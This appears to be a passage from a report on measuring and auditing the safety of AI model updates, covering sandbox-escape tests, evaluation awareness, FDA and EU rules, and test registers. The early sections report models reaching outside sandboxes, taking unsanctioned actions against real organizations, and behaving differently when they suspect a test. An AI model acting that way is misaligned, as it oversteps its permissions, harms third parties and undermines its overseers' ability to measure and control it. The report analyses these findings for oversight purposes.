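*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a related Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Faisal reports that Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of the scenarios, and that in 0.6% to 1.6% they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. A developer could accurately report a rate of 30%, 3% or 1% for similar behavior, depending on the test and on what counts as a failure.

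The instructions also affected how often models reached outside the sandbox. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its boundary made every model 68% to 96% less likely to do so. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed it by at most six points. Sampling error in the table above is about one point either way for the newer models, so changing the wording could shift the measured rate far more than enlarging the sample would. The models also ran without the safeguards of released products, and Anthropic stresses that Siren measures behavior under pressure, not how often escapes happen in real use.

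### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5 also misbehaved when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested its hacking abilities with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

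The explanation matters because an improvement that depends on recognizing a test may disappear in use. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of the scenarios. It misbehaves at rate a when it is suspicious and at rate b when it isn't. Then

test rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b.

If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, its misbehavior rate there will be close to b. The test measures only a weighted average of a and b, and adding scenarios can't separate them unless someone records when the model was suspicious. If suspicion always prevents misbehavior, a is zero and b is the test rate divided by 1 − s.

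cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures for s from a different set of tests. Investigators examined the models' internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It had done so in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. If those shares also applied to the sandbox scenarios, and a were zero, the unsuspecting rates would be 5.4% for Mythos 5.2 and 5.2% for Opus 5.5, which reverses their order. At a share of 90%, the rate for Mythos 5.2 would be 31%.

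Suspicion could explain the whole fall from 39% to 3.1% only if it prevented misbehavior in about 92% of the scenarios. The audit figure of 43% is far lower, so much of the improvement over Mythos 5 is probably real. This inference is weak because a sandbox with a tempting file just outside it may be easier to recognize as a test than an ordinary audit conversation.

Awareness can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told during evaluation that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models broke into real organizations' systems. If a model takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real, a is higher than b, and the test overstates the danger in ordinary use. cheema objects that Anthropic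 offered little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Reporting misbehavior separately for suspicious and unsuspicious runs would help, although the two groups may also differ in how tempting their scenarios were.

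## What regulators ask for and what they could check

Anthropic wrote its own sandbox scenarios, decided what counted as misbehavior and judged the results. Regulation takes some of these choices away from developers, or at least requires them to record those choices before the update. But the main rules for AI software set no error level. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with error rates and priors in far more detail for drug trials.

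### Change plans for medical software

A US manufacturer normally needs FDA's permission for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer get permission for a series of future changes at once. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The current advice for AI software is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final version from August 2025 that followed one from December 2024. A plan has three parts:

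1. A description of each planned change, including its effect on performance, how often updates will come, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device gets the same update.
2. A protocol that sets out the data, the retraining, the tests and the acceptance criteria in advance.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

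In the December 2024 text, FDA asks for a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on new data of the same kind may qualify, as may accepting images from another make of scanner, but changing the device's intended use does not. An update that follows the plan needs no new application, but one that departs from it probably does. A manufacturer that releases such an update without applying risks seizure of the product or an injunction.

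Caption Guidance, software that guides users through an ultrasound scan of the heart, was an early example of a device authorized with a change plan. FDA authorized it in February 2020. The regulation for this type of device requires protocols for future changes, including the metrics, acceptance criteria and analysis methods. According to Healthcare Dive, FDA has authorized change plans through all three of its main routes to market.

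FDA lets the manufacturer set the numbers in the acceptance criteria, and what a criterion means depends heavily on how the plan words it. Suppose a plan requires a sensitivity of at least 85% in a test on 100 patients who have the condition. If the observed figure has to reach 85%, a candidate with a true sensitivity of 82% will pass 26% of the time. If the 95% lower confidence bound has to reach 85%, the software must flag at least 92 of the 100 patients, and the same candidate will pass less than 1% of the time. Only the second version is a frequentist guarantee, but it also often rejects good software. A candidate with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass only 32% of the time.

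The FDA asks for test data that the algorithm never saw during training, generally from different sites. This keeps each test unbiased but doesn't limit the number of tests. The three parts of a plan don't include an error budget, and a manufacturer that decides not to deploy a candidate has not broken the plan, so it can apparently retrain and try again. With the looser criterion above, four candidates with a true sensitivity of 82%, each tested on new patients, have a 70% chance of producing at least one approval.

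A reviewer could set an error budget from information that FDA already requests. If the plan includes an update every three months for five years, a total error level of 5% divided equally among the 20 updates gives each one 0.25%. With the first section's limit of three failures per 1,000 uses, each candidate would then need 1,995 clean trials instead of 998.

The FDA suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for updates that software carries out automatically. A certified region of parameters would be one such boundary for models small enough to certify.

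The evidence mostly stays with the manufacturer. FDA expects the manufacturer to produce the same information it would otherwise have submitted and keep it in its own quality records. If the manufacturer later applies for something else, FDA wants a summary of the changes made under the plan but doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. FDA also recommends publishing the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, apart from trade secrets. An outsider may therefore know what an update had to achieve but not see the results showing that it did.

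Regulators are still developing other rules. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that an international forum of device regulators has also published guidance on change plans for software. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is also among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

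### Rules that compare a product with its predecessor

Many medical devices reach the US market because FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. The new device must have the same intended use. It may use different technology if the evidence shows that it is as safe and effective as the predicate and the technology raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This standard is a relative safety limit, but the law gives no error level for the comparison.

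The choice of predicate determines whether bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance over a series of acceptable updates, can occur. If the predicate had a change plan, the law requires a comparison with the version that FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. A series of small losses under the plan therefore can't lower the standard for the next device. But FDA says that the modified device can itself become a predicate once the agency has cleared it in a new submission. If FDA accepted a loss of two percentage points at each clearance, sensitivity could fall from 87% to 81% in three clearances. Comparing each new device with every earlier cleared version, as Feng and colleagues proposed for updates, would prevent this.

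French law on railways and other guided transport uses the principle *globalement au moins équivalent*, or "globally at least equivalent". The overall safety of a new or modified system must be at least as good as the existing level, or as that of existing systems that do a comparable job. A change can therefore make one hazard worse if it reduces others by enough, so a system could satisfy the rule while becoming more dangerous for one group, such as track workers.

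Neither rule requires anyone to state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues needed the assessor's confidence in this when they quantified this kind of argument. An official who accepts a claim of equivalence also relies on some such figure, even if it is unstated.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act regulates *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a *substantial modification*. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider planned at the start and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial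 modifications.

This exception resembles an FDA change plan but involves less outside review. For most kinds of high-risk system, the provider does the assessment itself, so the planned changes can take effect before any official has read them.

Article 9 of the Act requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand. It doesn't specify the thresholds or how certain the provider must be of meeting them. A provider could satisfy this wording with a confidence bound, a posterior probability or a simple observed rate.

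High-risk systems must also log events automatically. Providers have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. An auditor could use the logs to check whether the failure rate in use matches the one in the test, and whether the prior about the share of bad updates was wrong. Six months is short for this purpose, because an auditor who arrives a year after an update may find that the previous version's logs no longer exist and be unable to compare the two versions.

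The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 for most systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, at the latest. Whether they bind a developer today depends on that amendment. The separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

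Developers of the most capable models can follow the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply. Its safety chapter asks them to explain in a report why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think this explanation no longer holds, for example because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. If they plan to release such a change, they must complete the new assessment first. Developers can skip some requirements, including evaluation by independent outsiders, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

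The code therefore combines a judgment about acceptable risk with a comparison between versions, and sets no error level for either. It leaves the developer to decide whether an update is material. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users came before the code existed. A similar update today might not trigger a new assessment, because flattery would count only if the developer judged it to be large-scale manipulation.

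### Posterior probabilities in drug trials

FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is the fullest official treatment of the posterior guarantee, but it covers drugs and biological products such as vaccines, not AI software. FDA published it for comment on January 12, 2026, and Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still described it as a draft on June 5.

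In the approach that FDA describes, a trial succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c,

where the probability comes from the posterior, d is the true size of the treatment's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. For a software update, d could be the candidate's accuracy minus the current version's, and a could be minus the allowed loss. With c equal to 1 − δ, this is the first section's posterior guarantee.

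FDA gives three ways to choose a and c. The first is to calibrate them so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of succeeding, the usual limit for drug trials. This is a frequentist guarantee, even though the analysis is Bayesian. FDA considers this approach suitable when the prior contains little information, or when the Bayesian method is used only to run a complicated trial that adapts as results arrive.

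The second is to interpret the posterior directly. If it gives a 98% chance that the drug works, FDA and the company behind the trial (the *sponsor*) decide whether a 2% chance that it doesn't is small enough. FDA says this can suit trials that borrow evidence from earlier studies, provided the prior reflects that evidence accurately and completely. For example, the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that FDA approved in 2022, used a Bayesian model to include data from an earlier trial.

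The third way is to weigh the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of refusing a good one. Kaur's formula for AI red-team tests does the same, and it gives a 2.5% threshold for someone who thinks a wrong approval is 39 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

### How much a prior may contribute

FDA warns that evidence from adults can overwhelm a trial in children. Suppose earlier trials give a normally distributed prior for the effect, centered on 2, and the estimate from the children's trial will have a standard error of 1. The trial succeeds if the posterior chance of a positive effect is above 97.5%. The outcome then depends on the prior's standard deviation:

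| Prior from adult trials | Chance of benefit before the children's trial | Estimate needed from the trial | Chance that a useless drug succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 97.7% | 0.77 | 22% |
| Standard deviation 2 | 84.1% | 1.69 | 4.5% |
| No adult data (flat prior) | None stated | 1.96 | 2.5% |

In the first row, the drug meets the success criterion before any child has taken it. FDA usually addresses this by *discounting* the old evidence, which widens the prior but keeps its center, as in the second row. Some methods discount more heavily if the new results disagree with the old ones.

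FDA also asks sponsors to report measures such as the prior's *effective sample size*, the number of patients who would provide as much information as the prior does. In the first row, the adult data count for as many patients as the whole children's trial, and in the second for a quarter as many. For pass-or-fail tests, *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes a simple rule, which is to add the two parameters of a Beta prior. The Beta(0.9, 900) distribution that Littlewood and colleagues used for an old software version is therefore worth about 901 tests. If a new version has passed 1,000 tests, a reviewer would want to know that the prior supplied almost as much evidence as those tests did.

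FDA advises against using the false-positive rate to measure a prior's influence. Borrowing assumes that the old data are relevant, so it makes little sense to judge borrowing by what happens when the drug has no effect. Someone who doubts that the adult data are relevant would still want to know the 22% figure. FDA's requirements should reveal it, because FDA asks for simulations in which the prior conflicts with the data, including the case of no effect.

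### When a false-positive rate is not required

If FDA agrees that a trial design doesn't need to control the false-positive rate, the sponsor must instead show how often the trial would lead to correct conclusions. The sponsor does this by simulating trials with two priors. The *design prior* supplies the true effects, and the *analysis prior* is used to decide whether each simulated trial succeeds. FDA wants to see several plausible design priors, including pessimistic ones.

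The earlier example of a wrong prior shows why two priors are necessary. If the design prior matches the developer's prior of 10%, the simulation gives the promised 5% of bad updates among those approved, but with a design prior of 50% it gives 32%. A reviewer who saw only the first simulation would learn nothing about whether the developer's prior is right. Harrell's *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* makes the same point about drug trials. If the reviewer shares the analysis prior, the error rate is acceptable by definition, so the useful simulations are the ones where the priors differ.

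Statisticians disagree about the first approach, which ties a Bayesian rule to a false-positive rate. Harrell, who advises FDA on statistics, argues that decision-makers need the "chance that a positive result turns out to be nothing", which the false-positive rate doesn't give them. Ji reports this objection and thinks the effect of such calibration needs more study. *On the Calibration of Bayesian Success Criteria and Operating Characteristics* (Yang, Wang and Yuan, 2026) calls the choice and calibration of success criteria the fundamental challenge of FDA's framework.

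Regulators of AI updates also have good reason to keep the false-positive rate as a criterion. Drug sponsors can often base a prior on earlier randomized trials of the same drug, but a software developer is more likely to base one on its own record of updates. The developer can also change what it submits if the test is easy to pass.

FDA's draft also says that, before the trial, the sponsor should submit the full prior, the reasons for it, the simulation code, and every source of information that it used or excluded, including evidence against the drug. The sponsor should also explain how it avoided picking favorable studies. After the trial, it should report what the result would have been under other reasonable priors and provide the analysis code, software versions and random seeds. FDA mentions sceptical priors for cases in which several related drugs have already failed. A developer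 with a record of failed updates could use a sceptical prior in the same way.

### What an outsider would need

To check an approval, an auditor has to repeat the calculation. The last column of this table comes from the official texts, and the second and third are analysis based on how each method works.

| Definition | Needed to recompute the verdict | How a developer could manipulate it | What official texts already ask for |
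|---|---|---|---|
| Frequentist | Raw results, sampling plan, stopping rule, number of earlier attempts | Test until something passes, stop at a lucky moment, or discard failures as invalid trials | Acceptance criteria set in advance and independent test data (FDA change plans); metrics and thresholds set in advance (EU AI Act) |
| Posterior | Raw results, statistical model, prior and the evidence for it, code | Choose the prior after seeing the results, or leave out unfavorable evidence | Prior fixed and justified in advance, excluded sources, results under other priors, code and seeds (FDA draft, drugs and biologics only) |
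| Worst case | The uncertainty set, its source, the candidate or a model of how it behaves | Leave out the situations in which the candidate fails | Safety across the intended users and settings, but no formal set (FDA change plans) |

The arithmetic of a frequentist test is the easiest to check, but a single trial can change the verdict. In the first section's example, one failure in 1,000 trials turned approval into refusal. A developer could avoid the refusal by deciding afterwards that the failed trial was invalid. The auditor therefore needs the rules for excluding trials, proof that those rules existed before testing began, and the results of every excluded trial.

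An auditor can assess a posterior guarantee without accepting the developer's prior or choosing another one, by finding the prior at which the decision changes. For example, suppose good updates fail at a rate of 0.001 and bad ones at 0.004, and a candidate has passed 600 trials without a failure. The posterior chance that it is bad is below 5% if the prior chance was below about 24%. The auditor can then ask whether fewer than a quarter of this developer's updates have been bad, which is easier to settle than the exact prior. This works well here because the prior is one number. With a prior over thousands of transition probabilities, there is no single value at which the decision changes.

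A worst-case claim is easier to refute than to confirm. If the developer publishes the set, anyone can disprove the claim by finding one situation in the set where the candidate breaks the limit. Confirming the claim can be much harder, and is NP-hard for the sets that Petrik and colleagues studied. A certified box of parameters is an exception, because an auditor with the model and the test data can quickly repeat the interval calculation. In every case, the hardest thing to audit is whether the set is large enough. For the risk scores, that depended on the safety factor that Ben-Michael and colleagues chose.

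A developer can also make a rule that exceeds the false-positive limit appear to meet it by choosing the random seed. Suppose the rule's true false-positive rate is 2.7%, the limit is 2.5%, and the developer estimates the rate from 10,000 simulated trials. The estimate will fall at or below the limit about 11% of the time. A developer who runs the simulation with ten different seeds has about a 70% chance of getting at least one passing estimate, and can then truthfully report that seed and its result. An auditor who reruns the code with the same seed will get the same misleading number. The auditor should choose a new seed or ask for a simulation large enough that the seed doesn't matter.

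### A register of every test

All three definitions share a weakness, because a developer can show an auditor one successful test without disclosing the failures. Under a lifetime error budget that shrinks as in continual validation, a first candidate needed 1,163 clean trials in the earlier comparison and a tenth needed 2,696. A record of 1,500 clean trials would be enough for the first but not the tenth, and the auditor can't tell from the record which candidate was tested.

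US law requires drug sponsors to register most trials after the first phase on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and to report summary results there, whether or not the drug worked. Neither FDA's change plans nor the EU AI Act creates a comparable public register of tests on software updates. A manufacturer's quality records may include failed tests. An FDA inspector could ask to see those records, but a hospital choosing between two products could not.

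A register for AI updates could be simple. Before each test, the developer would record the date, the safety limit, the error level or prior, the source of the test data and the version that serves as the benchmark. It would also record a cryptographic hash of the candidate, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that it couldn't later substitute a different model unnoticed. After the test, the developer would add the result, whatever it was.

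The same entries would help with each definition. A frequentist auditor could count the attempts and check the error budget. A Bayesian could estimate how often this developer's updates are bad, as long as someone follows up on the approved ones. A worst-case reviewer could see whether the uncertainty set shrank after a candidate failed. Because every entry names its benchmark, anyone could check whether the standard had fallen from one version to the next.

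A developer with a copy of the official test data can privately test hundreds of candidates and register only the best one. To prevent this, the regulator or an independent laboratory would have to hold the data and report only whether each candidate passed, as in Feng and colleagues' method for reusing test data. For a language model, the laboratory would also have to keep the test prompts out of future training data, and would probably need to replace them regularly.
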